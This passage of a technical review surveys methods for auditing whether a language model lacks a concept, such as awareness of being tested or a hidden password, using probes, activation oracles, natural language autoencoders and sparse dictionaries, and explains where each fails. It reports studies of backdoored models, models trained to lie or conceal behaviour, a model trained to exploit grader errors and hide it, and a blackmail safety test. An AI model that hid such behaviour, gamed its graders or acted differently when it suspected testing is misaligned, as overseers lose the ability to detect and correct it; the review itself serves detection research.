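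The test was also easier than an audit for absence. The researchers built the probe without the trigger, but they needed the trigger to produce the prompts on which the probe succeeded. An auditor who applied the same vector only to prompts dated 2023 would have seen nothing unusual. Anthropic's probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a deployed model, where the trigger may eventually appear, than to such an audit. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier detection methods for presupposing a form of trigger or labelled examples of the behaviour. Its method is meant to detect a tendency to cheat on tasks from activations on ordinary prompts.

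Later studies have found signals for many planted behaviours, with some important exceptions. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the best AUROC of linear probes on language models with planted triggers averaged 0.935 (median 0.993). Some probes did well even on the vectors that enter the first layer, before the model has computed anything. These probes were probably just detecting the trigger's text, because they did no better than guessing on those vectors once the ordinary data included a false trigger.

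In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) added the direction of a similar probe to the activations of models with several kinds of planted behaviour. This produced the behaviour on 41% to 100% of prompts without a trigger, depending on the kind. Subtracting the direction reduced the success of triggered attacks by at most 44%, and by less than 5% for three of the six kinds they tested. They interpret the direction as a general tendency to misbehave rather than the specific features behind each behaviour.

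The results were worse when Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models based on Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 to conceal a fact or behaviour. These models mention what they are hiding in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. When a prompt led models to lie, each detector's median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies, where 0.5 is chance) was between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models trained to lie, one activation probe fell to 0.52 and another to 0.65.

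The second probe still worked well when a prompt produced the same kind of concealment, so the training seems to have caused the probe's failure. A language model that judged the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify that the models were lying.

Cooney, Africa and Irving also point out that proving a test model is lying requires showing that it believes something else, which is itself a form of lie detection. Test models therefore tend to tell lies that somebody can already detect, so sensitivity measured on them probably overstates a detector's sensitivity to the lies that worry auditors most.

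### Probes that fail on new kinds of input

A probe can also fail when the concept is present but the inputs differ from its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural-network probes on LLaMA 30b's activations for true and false statements. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts outside their training data, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to only 53% to 60%.

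A score of 37% indicates a signal, because reversing the probe's answers would make it right 63% of the time. But an auditor who tested equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements would see an average of about 60% and might conclude that the signal was weak.

*Truth is Universal* attributes the failure to a two-dimensional subspace in which true and false statements separate. As a simplified example of how this could happen, suppose every true statement scores +1 on a first direction and every false one −1. On a second direction, true statements score +2 and false ones −2, but the signs are reversed for negated statements.

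For statements without a negation, the difference between the true and false group means is proportional to (1, 2). A true negated statement has coordinates (1, −2), so its score along that vector is 1 − 4 = −3, and the probe classifies it as false. If the training data has equal numbers of statements with and without a negation, the second direction cancels out and the probe uses only the first, which classifies all of them correctly.

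Probes for deception have similar problems in newer models. Goyal and colleagues trained theirs on replies to prompts that sometimes told the model to deceive. With all the data and access available, AUROC averaged 0.99 on that kind of lie and 0.67 on new kinds. It was about 0.49 in Llama and 0.47 in Mistral for lies in which harmful intent in the prompt changed the model's usual answer. On average, more training data slightly reduced performance on new kinds, possibly because the probes fitted the original kind more closely.

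A probe can fail on unfamiliar data even when the activations contain the information. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three unfamiliar deception datasets. When they restricted the probes to a small set of suitable directions from the original training activations, the probes did nearly as well as ones trained directly on the new data. Finding those directions is harder. A language model that chose them from example texts closed 78% of the gap on one dataset and 25% on another.

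More varied training data can help probes handle unfamiliar inputs. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean tests of Gemma 3 models failed badly when the style of the text changed. Training the probes on several styles raised their average AUROC to about 0.98 on styles they had not seen.

The inputs must vary in more than topic, though. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, but the lies shared a template, and the probe may have learned to detect that instead of lying. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false, and there is no obvious reason to expect a probe for false statements to detect this kind of deception.

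An auditor may not notice such failures if she has no labelled examples of the relevant kind of input. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) studied methods for tasks that people can't label reliably. Many of the methods picked up the most prominent difference between examples, such as political leaning, instead of the one specified in the prompt. Canavan and colleagues warn that this kind of failure can go unnoticed until it does serious harm.

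### Choosing what to search

For the invented audit, a reasonable plan would be:

1. Choose the inputs first. The auditor lists the kinds of conversation that the claim should cover and the signs of a test that might occur in each. She collects tests and ordinary conversations that match in topic, length and style, and includes false signs, such as a user who mentions an exam. She keeps at least one whole kind of test out of the training data.
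2. Read every fourth layer, from layer 4 to layer 32. This relies on neighbouring layers being similar, so she checks the layers in between for a natural concept that she knows is there.
3. Define positions by role. She reads the end of the user's first message, the end of the last message and the end of the model's final reply, and adds the highest ten-token average. With eight layers, that makes 32 looks.
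4. Fix the cutoff for the whole search by shuffling labels, using conversations of the same lengths as in the final test.
5. Plant the concept in a random layer for only a few tokens, run the whole search and record how often it succeeds. She does this separately for each kind of conversation, because an average could hide a kind in which the search nearly always fails.

The ten-token averages use every token, so the plan covers 16,000 of the 64,000 vectors in a 2,000-token conversation. Listing the gaps is more useful than stating "We searched 25% of the activations", which leaves out the inputs and treats all vectors as equally likely to contain the concept. The list could read, "We did not search the other 24 layers, conversations longer than 2,000 tokens, languages other than English or conversations in which the model uses tools. We tested five signs that a conversation is a test, and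 the model may respond to other signs."

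## Asking a trained reader about activations

A trained reader is a language model trained to describe another model's activations, or answer questions about them, in ordinary language. In the invented audit, the auditor would need new labelled conversations for each concept, and a trained reader spares her most of that work. She can ask it whether the model thinks it is being tested, then ask about a password, without training anything new. But a trained reader can also fail to report something it has read, so a null result has one more possible cause.

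### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such readers on a wider range of tasks than earlier researchers had, and named them activation oracles. An oracle starts as a copy of the model under study, which researchers call the subject. Training leaves the copy's original weights alone and adds a small correction to each weight matrix, a technique known as LoRA. To ask about one of the subject's replies, a researcher takes four steps:

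1. She runs the subject and saves one layer's activation at every token of the reply.
2. She writes a prompt for the oracle, with a question and one placeholder token for each saved activation.
3. She adds each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. She lets the oracle write its answer.

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard recipe combines question-and-answer pairs about conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and a task in which the oracle predicts the tokens before or after a run of activations from web text. The prediction task needs no human labels. The conversations begin with an instruction that fixes some property, such as that the assistant will bring up quantum mechanics, and researchers write questions about that property.

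Karvonen and colleagues then tested their oracles on material very unlike the training data. One subject had learned to play Taboo, in which it had to lead the user to the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle reported both the subject's aim and the word.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* warns that an oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text alone. Good performance on conversations that openly discuss a concept is therefore little evidence that the oracle could report a concept that the subject represents but that does not appear in the text.

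### Descriptions without a question

An auditor who asks "Does the model think this is a test?" has already suggested an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a reader that takes no question. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the subject. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a written description, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild h from the description alone. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

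FVE = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²)/(average ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation, so a reconstructor that always outputs the mean would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. Both models are first trained on text summaries written by Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the score to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

A natural language autoencoder suits an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian long before any Russian appeared in the reply. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They doubt that anyone would have thought to ask an oracle the right question. They also give more weight to an unprompted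 mention than to an oracle's answer, since an oracle can guess a plausible answer from the wording of the question.

An unprompted omission doesn't necessarily carry more weight too. A description is about 500 tokens long, and the loss rewards whatever most helps rebuild the activation, whether or not an auditor cares about it. Mentioning a concept that is equally strong in every activation doesn't help at all, because the reconstructor can learn it as a constant. Even at a score of 0.8, the reconstruction misses a fifth of the variance.

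Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report two clear misses. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 has the chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it. The model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions of its activations mentioned it. The researchers had read descriptions for only 50 randomly chosen tokens from each reply, which was several thousand tokens long. If the passage stating the suspicion takes up 1% of a reply, 50 random tokens miss it 61% of the time. Sampling doesn't fully explain the miss, though, because the descriptions of tokens right beside the passage didn't mention a test either.

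The other miss depended on the layer. Researchers had trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. An autoencoder for a layer just before the midpoint named this motive, sometimes citing the invented study where the model had learned about the errors. Autoencoders for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular errors but did not name the motive.

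### The secret-word experiments

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested whether an oracle works better when it is trained on the model it will examine. They trained 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, to use a secret word without saying it. There were four of these subjects for each of five words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book"). Two were cooperative and gave clues, and two were strict and learned to refuse attempts to extract the word. In each pair, one subject was trained only on secret-word conversations, while half of the other's training data was ordinary conversation.

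They trained one oracle on activations from the original Qwen3-8B (the base oracle) and others on activations from the secret-word subjects. The training questions were the same for every oracle. They then put the question "What is the secret word in this text?" to each oracle, using layer 18 activations from the subjects' replies to five kinds of prompt, with 100 prompts of each kind. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the exact word, for cooperative subjects trained only on secret-word conversations, averaged over the five words:

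| What the subject was doing | Base oracle | Oracle trained on a different word | Oracle trained on the same word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Giving a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Responding to an attempt to extract the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Thinking of the word silently | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Giving a fixed neutral reply, such as "I understand" | 68% | 4% | under 1% |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

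Bersia and Gaintseva present the figures in the first row as averages over all kinds of prompt, but their detailed results show that these figures are for the hints only. The averages over all five kinds are 64%, 35% and 14%. Counting close associates, such as "banner" for "flag", changes the first row to 99%, 86% and 51%, which still leaves a gap.

Bersia and Gaintseva call the oracles trained on the same word "anti-readers" and describe the blind spot as specific to the concept. The fourth row suggests that training also causes a more general loss. An oracle could guess the word from clues in a hint, but even with fixed replies, which contain no clues, the base oracle found the word 68% of the time. Training on any secret-word subject almost eliminated this ability, even for other words.

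The effect was smaller when half of the subject's training data was ordinary conversation. The three types of oracle then scored 78%, 73% and 66% on hints. The effect was also smaller for strict subjects, partly because even the base oracle found the word in only 44% of their replies to requests for a hint.

### Where the word was lost

An oracle that doesn't output "leaf" may have received no information about the word, or it may have received the information and failed to turn it into an answer. To find out which, Bersia and Gaintseva trained linear probes on each oracle's activations at layer 33 to identify the subject's hidden word from the five possibilities. On hints, the probe was 94% accurate for the base oracle and 93% accurate for the "leaf" oracle, compared with 20% for guessing. Even if all the errors for the "leaf" oracle were on "leaf" examples, the probe would still have identified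 about 65% of those examples.

They also applied the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate activation by the matrix that normally scores the vocabulary after the last layer. When the oracles read hints about "leaf", the word's median rank was 3 out of about 152,000 tokens in the base oracle and 8,788 in the "leaf" oracle. The "leaf" oracle's confidence did not indicate a problem, since it assigned an average probability of 0.86 to its first choice of word in the same situation, compared with 0.80 for the base oracle.

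The probes that Bersia and Gaintseva trained on the subjects were at least 98% accurate at every layer tested and on every kind of prompt, including unrelated questions. But they acknowledge that this result has a weakness, because activations from the same subjects appeared in both the training and the test data. Each subject may have quirks from its own training, so a probe could have learned to recognise four particular models instead of the word they shared. Probes trained on one type of subject transferred well to other types, which makes this less likely, but that check left out the unrelated questions. The probes inside the oracles have the same weakness, because only two subjects supplied the activations for each word.

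Layer ablation gives evidence that doesn't depend on a probe. Bersia and Gaintseva removed the LoRA correction from six layers of the oracle at a time and measured the probability the oracle gave to its own word, using 20 hint replies for each word. Removing the correction from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability for all five words. For "flag", it rose from 0.25 to about 0.73, close to the base oracle's 0.76. For "leaf", it rose only from 0.14 to about 0.29, while the base oracle gave 0.63. Information about the word itself must therefore have reached the oracle, and the corrections in those layers helped keep it out of the answer.

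Bersia and Gaintseva don't identify the exact computation responsible. The training data is one plausible cause. The "leaf" subject's activations carry a trace of "leaf" almost everywhere, but the correct answers to the training questions hardly ever involve leaves. An oracle that let the trace affect its answers would make more errors, so it would learn to ignore the trace. If so, an auditor who trains an oracle on a suspect model risks teaching the oracle to ignore what is unusual about that model.

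### Testing the reader on the very concept

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is hiding a particular word, and that her oracle never names that word by mistake. If the oracle has the base oracle's 94% sensitivity on hints, a null answer lowers her estimate to 2.5%. With 35% sensitivity, the same answer lowers it only to 22%. She can't tell from the answer alone which sensitivity applies.

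The oracles' sensitivity may have been close to zero for unrelated questions, where every oracle scored 0%. Another of Bersia and Gaintseva's measurements suggests that the subjects still represented the word at the time. They subtracted the original model's average activation from each cooperative subject's and applied the logit lens to the difference. "Moon" ranked 352nd, "wave" 716th and "leaf" 734th, compared with a median of about 75,000 for mismatched words. A quirk unrelated to the word would not explain those ranks. The trace was there on average, though it may have been too weak to read in a single reply.

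The auditor therefore needs a positive control for the reader that uses the same concept whose absence she wants to claim, not just a similar one. Bersia and Gaintseva trained one subject to hide both "leaf" and "moon". On that subject's hints, the "leaf" oracle gave "moon" an average probability of 0.24 but "leaf" only 0.01, while the "moon" oracle gave "leaf" 0.07. An auditor who tested the "leaf" oracle only on "moon" would have concluded that it was working.

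For the deleted password, she could train several copies of the model to use the password without revealing it, then ask the same oracle the same question about the same layer and kinds of prompt. She should keep these copies out of the oracle's training data, since training on them may create the blind spot. She should also report the result for each copy, since replies from one copy share its quirks. If she trained the oracle on the suspect model, it would be useful to compare it with a second oracle trained on a version from before the model could have learned the password.

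The concept "this conversation is a test" is harder to plant, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a way to vary it. Adding a direction for evaluation awareness to Claude Opus 4.6's activations made the descriptions mention testing more often, and subtracting it made them mention testing less often. An auditor could plant that direction as her positive control. The researchers also found that rewriting test prompts to look more realistic never increased the number of mentions, and reduced it on some tests. They caution that their measure is for comparisons, not for estimating how strongly the model believes it is being tested, so a count of zero doesn't mean zero awareness.

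An auditor using an oracle should also vary the wording of the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings changed the scores by up to 10 percentage points.

### Information that a model doesn't put into words

Even a reader without a blind spot may find some kinds of information hard to express. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, investigates which parts of an activation a model can report. It uses a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute how a small change to an activation h at token t affects the final layer at that token and every later one, and average over a thousand prompts:

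J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then by the matrix that scores the vocabulary gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Each word has its own direction in activation space, and the researchers treat a combination of a few of these directions as the verbalizable part of an activation.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each item's vector into a verbalizable part and a remainder. The verbalizable part made up only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. When they swapped that part for another item's, the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in only 5%.

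A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width and broke the new lines at about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. No numbers appeared in the lens readings, and changing the lens directions for numbers in the forties to those for the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line in one such passage, numbers appeared at twenty token positions. The model answered 46, and the same change made it answer 65.

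These experiments tested what a model can report about itself. A trained reader receives the whole activation, including the remainder, and might learn to describe information that the subject can't. Neither experiment tested an oracle or a natural language autoencoder, so they don't establish that a trained reader would miss the line length. But such readers start as copies of the subject, so there is some reason to expect similar limits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the same concern about hidden triggers, which a model may be unable to describe even when mechanistic methods can detect them. A good reconstruction score doesn't remove this concern. An autoencoder with a score of 0.8 leaves out 20% of the variance in activations, and the verbalizable part accounted for at most 10% in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

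Some evidence is encouraging for the invented audit, because the Jacobian lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while a model was taking a safety test. Models can therefore represent at least some suspicion of a test in verbalizable form. A model might still adjust its behaviour in tests automatically, as it does when it breaks lines. The auditor's control should therefore include cases where the model uses the concept without being asked about it, because a question can bring information into verbalizable form that would not otherwise be there.

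## Searching a sparse dictionary for the concept

Sparse dictionaries seem ideal for claims of absence because nobody has to choose a concept or label examples before training one, but so far no dictionary has come close to listing all of a model's features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes how many researchers have hoped to use a complete list to check safety properties. An auditor with such a list could look for "this conversation is a test" and, if it was missing, conclude that the model lacks the concept.

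### Training a sparse autoencoder

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that is now several generations old. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, computes a strength for each dictionary entry i:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i·x + b_i)

Here x is the activation, training sets w_i and b_i, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each entry's direction d_i by its strength and adds up the results, together with a constant vector c:

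x̂ = c + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Training reduces the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)‖d_i‖

The first term measures how much of the activation the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The second, an L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the strength of each active entry, so most entries end up at zero on any given token. The penalty includes the length ‖d_i‖ because otherwise training could reduce it without changing the reconstruction, by halving the strengths and doubling the lengths of the directions. The three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million entries, and in each, fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

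The penalty can also hide weak concepts. Suppose an activation contains a concept with strength a, along a direction of length 1 that is perpendicular to everything else active. If the dictionary records the concept with strength f, this adds (a − f)² + λf to the loss, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. The recorded strength is therefore too low by λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5 and scaled the activations so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical activation would have length 64, and any concept with strength below 2.5 would be missing from the entries.

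Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) uses a method called TopK, which keeps only the k strongest entries on each token and needs no penalty on strength.

### Looking up a concept

The easiest search is by label. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts a dictionary of 131,072 entries for one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google chat model. Two language models labelled entry 4655, one as "references to boroughs or local government entities" and the other as "boroughs", so a search for "local government" would match only the first label.

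An auditor can also search by activation, running the model on texts that contain the concept and seeing which entries become active. If she also has texts without the concept, she can rank the entries by how much their average activation differs between the two groups.

Finally, she can compare each entry's direction with a probe's weights or a reading vector. This works only if she already has a direction for the concept, so it mainly tests whether the dictionary contains something that another method has found.

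To conclude from a missing entry that the concept is absent, a researcher has to assume that the concept was common enough in the dictionary's training data, that training gave it its own entry, that this entry is active whenever the concept is present, and that she would recognise the entry in her search. Experiments have shown that each of these assumptions can fail.

### Concepts too rare for the dictionary

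Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet in their largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To find out why, they checked 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common names nearly always had an entry, and rare ones usually didn't. A dictionary with N live entries (entries that are ever active in a large sample of text) had an even chance of including a name that appears slightly less than once in N tokens. Only about 12 million of the 34 million entries in their largest dictionary were live. By this rule, a dictionary needs around a billion live entries to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

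The loss explains the pattern, because an entry reduces the error only on tokens where it is active. An entry for a concept that is a tenth as common therefore reduces the average error by a tenth as much. Since the number of entries is limited, they go to the common concepts.

Suppose that one in 1,000 conversations in the dictionary's training data is a test, and that conversations average 500 tokens. If the concept "this conversation is a test" is active on ten tokens of each test, it occurs once in 50,000 tokens, and a dictionary with 131,072 live entries will probably include it. If it is active on only one token of each test, the auditor needs a dictionary with about half a million live entries for an even chance of finding it there.

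A dictionary with no entry for a concept may still represent it through a combination of other entries. Templeton and colleagues point out that entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. An auditor looking for a single New York City entry would miss this combination.

### The wrong training data

Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in the dictionary's training data mattered more than its frequency in the model's training data, because the two datasets were very similar. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) changed only the dictionary's data. They trained two dictionaries on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, each with 32,768 entries and each on 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, a collection of mostly web text, and the other used conversations with chatbots.

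They then looked for the model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction makes the model much less likely to refuse harmful requests, so the model clearly uses it. A single entry from the chat dictionary approximated the direction so well that it took more than 32 entries from the Pile dictionary to do better. Of the Pile entries whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless instructions, the first was often active at the end of the model's own replies and the second on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile dictionary did have an entry for harmful subjects in general, but none specific to requests the model should refuse.

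The usual quality score would have given little warning, because on conversations the Pile dictionary still explained 75% of the variance in activations, compared with 81% for the chat dictionary. The training data also mattered more than which version of the model supplied the activations. A dictionary trained on chat data using the base model (the version before chat training) reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the Pile using the chat model.

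Kissane and colleagues studied one small model and trained only one dictionary on each dataset, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, an auditor should check which dataset a public dictionary was trained on. For example, the Neuronpedia page for the Gemma chat model lists the Pile as its dataset.

### Entries that absorb a broader concept

Even when a concept has its own entry, the entry can be silent on some inputs where the concept is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, traced this to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network has one direction for "starts with S" and a perpendicular one for the word "short", both of length 1. The token "short" contains both. A dictionary can rebuild its activation perfectly in two ways, if we ignore the small understatement calculated earlier:

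| Arrangement | Entries active on "short" | L1 penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate entries for "starts with S" and "short" | 2 | 2λ |
| One "short" entry that also contains the "starts with S" direction | 1 | 1.41λ |

The 1.41 is the length of the combined direction, √2. Training therefore favours the second arrangement, where the "starts with S" entry is active on other S words but not on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. They reproduced it with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When one occurred only with another, the entry for the broader feature did not activate whenever the narrower one was active.

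They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One entry was active on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could give the word's first letter and a linear probe could read it. On that token, an entry for the word "short" was active instead, and setting it to zero impaired the model's ability to name the letter. After they removed the part of this entry that lay along the probe's direction, setting the entry to zero no longer had a significant effect, so that part had carried the information about the letter.

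Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones, and no dictionary's entries identified first letters as well as the linear probes did. Dictionaries with more entries, or fewer active at once, had more absorption. *SAEBench*, a set of tests for dictionaries, now measures absorption, and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) again reports high absorption when few entries are active. For an auditor, a bigger dictionary is more likely to include a rare concept but also more likely to have gaps in its coverage of broad ones.

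"This conversation is a test" is a broad concept. Narrower entries, such as one for multiple-choice exam questions or one for stories about an AI facing shutdown, could absorb it. If the auditor finds the general entry and it is inactive on a conversation, she can't conclude that the model failed to recognise the test, because a narrower entry may have activated instead.

Larger dictionaries also split concepts into finer ones. A single entry for San Francisco in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary corresponds to eleven in their largest. Splitting is easier to handle than absorption because the auditor can fit a small probe to several entries at once and test whether together they predict the concept.

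### A different seed gives a different list

The random seed that sets a dictionary's initial weights affects which entries it learns. Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries from different seeds on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same data in the same order. Each dictionary had 32,768 entries. They paired entries across the two dictionaries to make the paired directions as similar as possible overall, and counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42% of entries were shared. Two dictionaries of 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

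Training more dictionaries helped less than it would have if misses were independent. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of entries had no counterpart in the other eight. If each entry had an independent 42% chance of a counterpart in each other dictionary, that share would be only about 1% (0.58⁸). The misses are therefore strongly correlated. Some entries appear almost every time and others almost never, so failing to find a concept in eight dictionaries can be much weaker evidence of its absence than eight independent failures would be.

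Entries without a counterpart tended to be harder to interpret, but many had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK ones did, and earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries had found over 90% of entries in common. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, but not an exhaustive list of the features a model uses.

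Nobody knows how many concepts a language model has, so these experiments can't measure the share that a dictionary misses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured it using synthetic data with known features. The conference version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. If a real dictionary had a sensitivity of 9%, failing to find an entry would lower the auditor's belief that the concept is present only from 30% to about 29%. Synthetic features may be harder or easier to recover than real ones, but the result shows that a good reconstruction score doesn't prove the dictionary is complete.

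### Entries with misleading labels

A label written from a few example texts can easily be wrong. One dictionary entry from Templeton and colleagues was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python program, which might suggest the label "typos in code". In further tests, it was also active on division by zero, invalid inputs and several other kinds of programming error, but not on a misspelling in ordinary English. An auditor searching the labels for "division by zero" would have missed this entry if it had been labelled "typos in code".

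A label can also fit only an entry's strongest activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" because the entry is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that weaker activations are less specific. They also report more difficulty measuring how reliably an entry responds to every text that fits its label, which a claim of absence depends on.

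Paulo and Belrose generated explanations for all the entries in two of their dictionaries and tested how well each explanation distinguished texts where its entry was active from texts where it wasn't. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the explanations scored below 0.62. A search by label is therefore subject to labelling errors as well as gaps in the dictionary. Searching by activation avoids the labelling errors but requires examples of the concept.

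### How dictionaries compare with plain probes

An auditor who has labelled examples can fit a linear probe without a dictionary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether a dictionary would improve on this. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and ran Gemma-2-9B on the texts. For the dictionary probes, they kept the 16 or 128 entries whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They then imagined a researcher who tries several methods on each task and uses whichever does best on validation data.

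Adding dictionary probes to five ordinary methods changed which method was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks and slightly lowered the average score on test data. Dictionary probes didn't help on average when training examples were scarce, when one class was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, the probes often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

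Other teams found similar results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that dictionaries did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. They made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of this result. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether dictionary entries could identify answerable questions. Plain probes did better within a single kind of data, and the dictionary entries transferred inconsistently to new kinds.

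These results make sense because a dictionary entry is close to a linear probe trained without labels for the concept. Its encoder takes a weighted sum of the activation and sets negative results to zero. There is little reason to expect an entry to beat a probe trained with labels. If a well-trained linear probe has already failed to find the concept, a failed dictionary search adds less evidence of absence than an independent search would, because both methods are likely to miss the same nonlinear representations.

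A dictionary might still be useful when nobody has thought of the concept or can label it. Kantamneni and colleagues tried some such tasks, including finding faults in a dataset, but got similar results from simpler methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that dictionaries repeatedly looked promising until the team tried harder to find a good alternative. It also warns that reconstruction loss, which newer designs have improved, may be a poor guide to usefulness.

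### Concepts that seemed new in a chat model

A developer might claim that a concept is absent from an earlier version of a model, for example that "this conversation is a test" first appeared during chat training. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, a kind of dictionary that seemed able to support such claims. A crosscoder takes in the activations of two models on the same text. For each entry, it computes a single strength f and learns two directions, d_base to rebuild the base model's activations and d_chat to rebuild the chat model's. The L1 penalty for an entry is proportional to f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖). If d_base shrinks to zero, the entry contributes nothing to rebuilding the base model's activations, and the concept appears to be new in the chat model.

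Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. By the standard measure, 3,176 entries were "chat-only", meaning that d_base was at most a fifth as long as d_chat. This label implies that the base model lacks the entry's concept. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the penalty could cause an entry to be labelled chat-only even though the base model has the concept.

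They call one complete shrinkage. By the earlier calculation, a concept weaker than λ/2 goes unrecorded. If λ is 5, a concept with strength 10 in the chat model and 2 in the base model would have a base direction of length zero, so the concept would look entirely new in the chat model.

The other is latent decoupling, where a chat-only entry represents the concept for the chat model while different entries represent it for the base model. The L1 penalty gives no reason to prefer a shared entry:

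| How the crosscoder stores a shared concept | L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ | Active entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One entry for both models | f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) | 1 |
| One entry for each model | f‖d_base‖ + f‖d_chat‖ | 2 |

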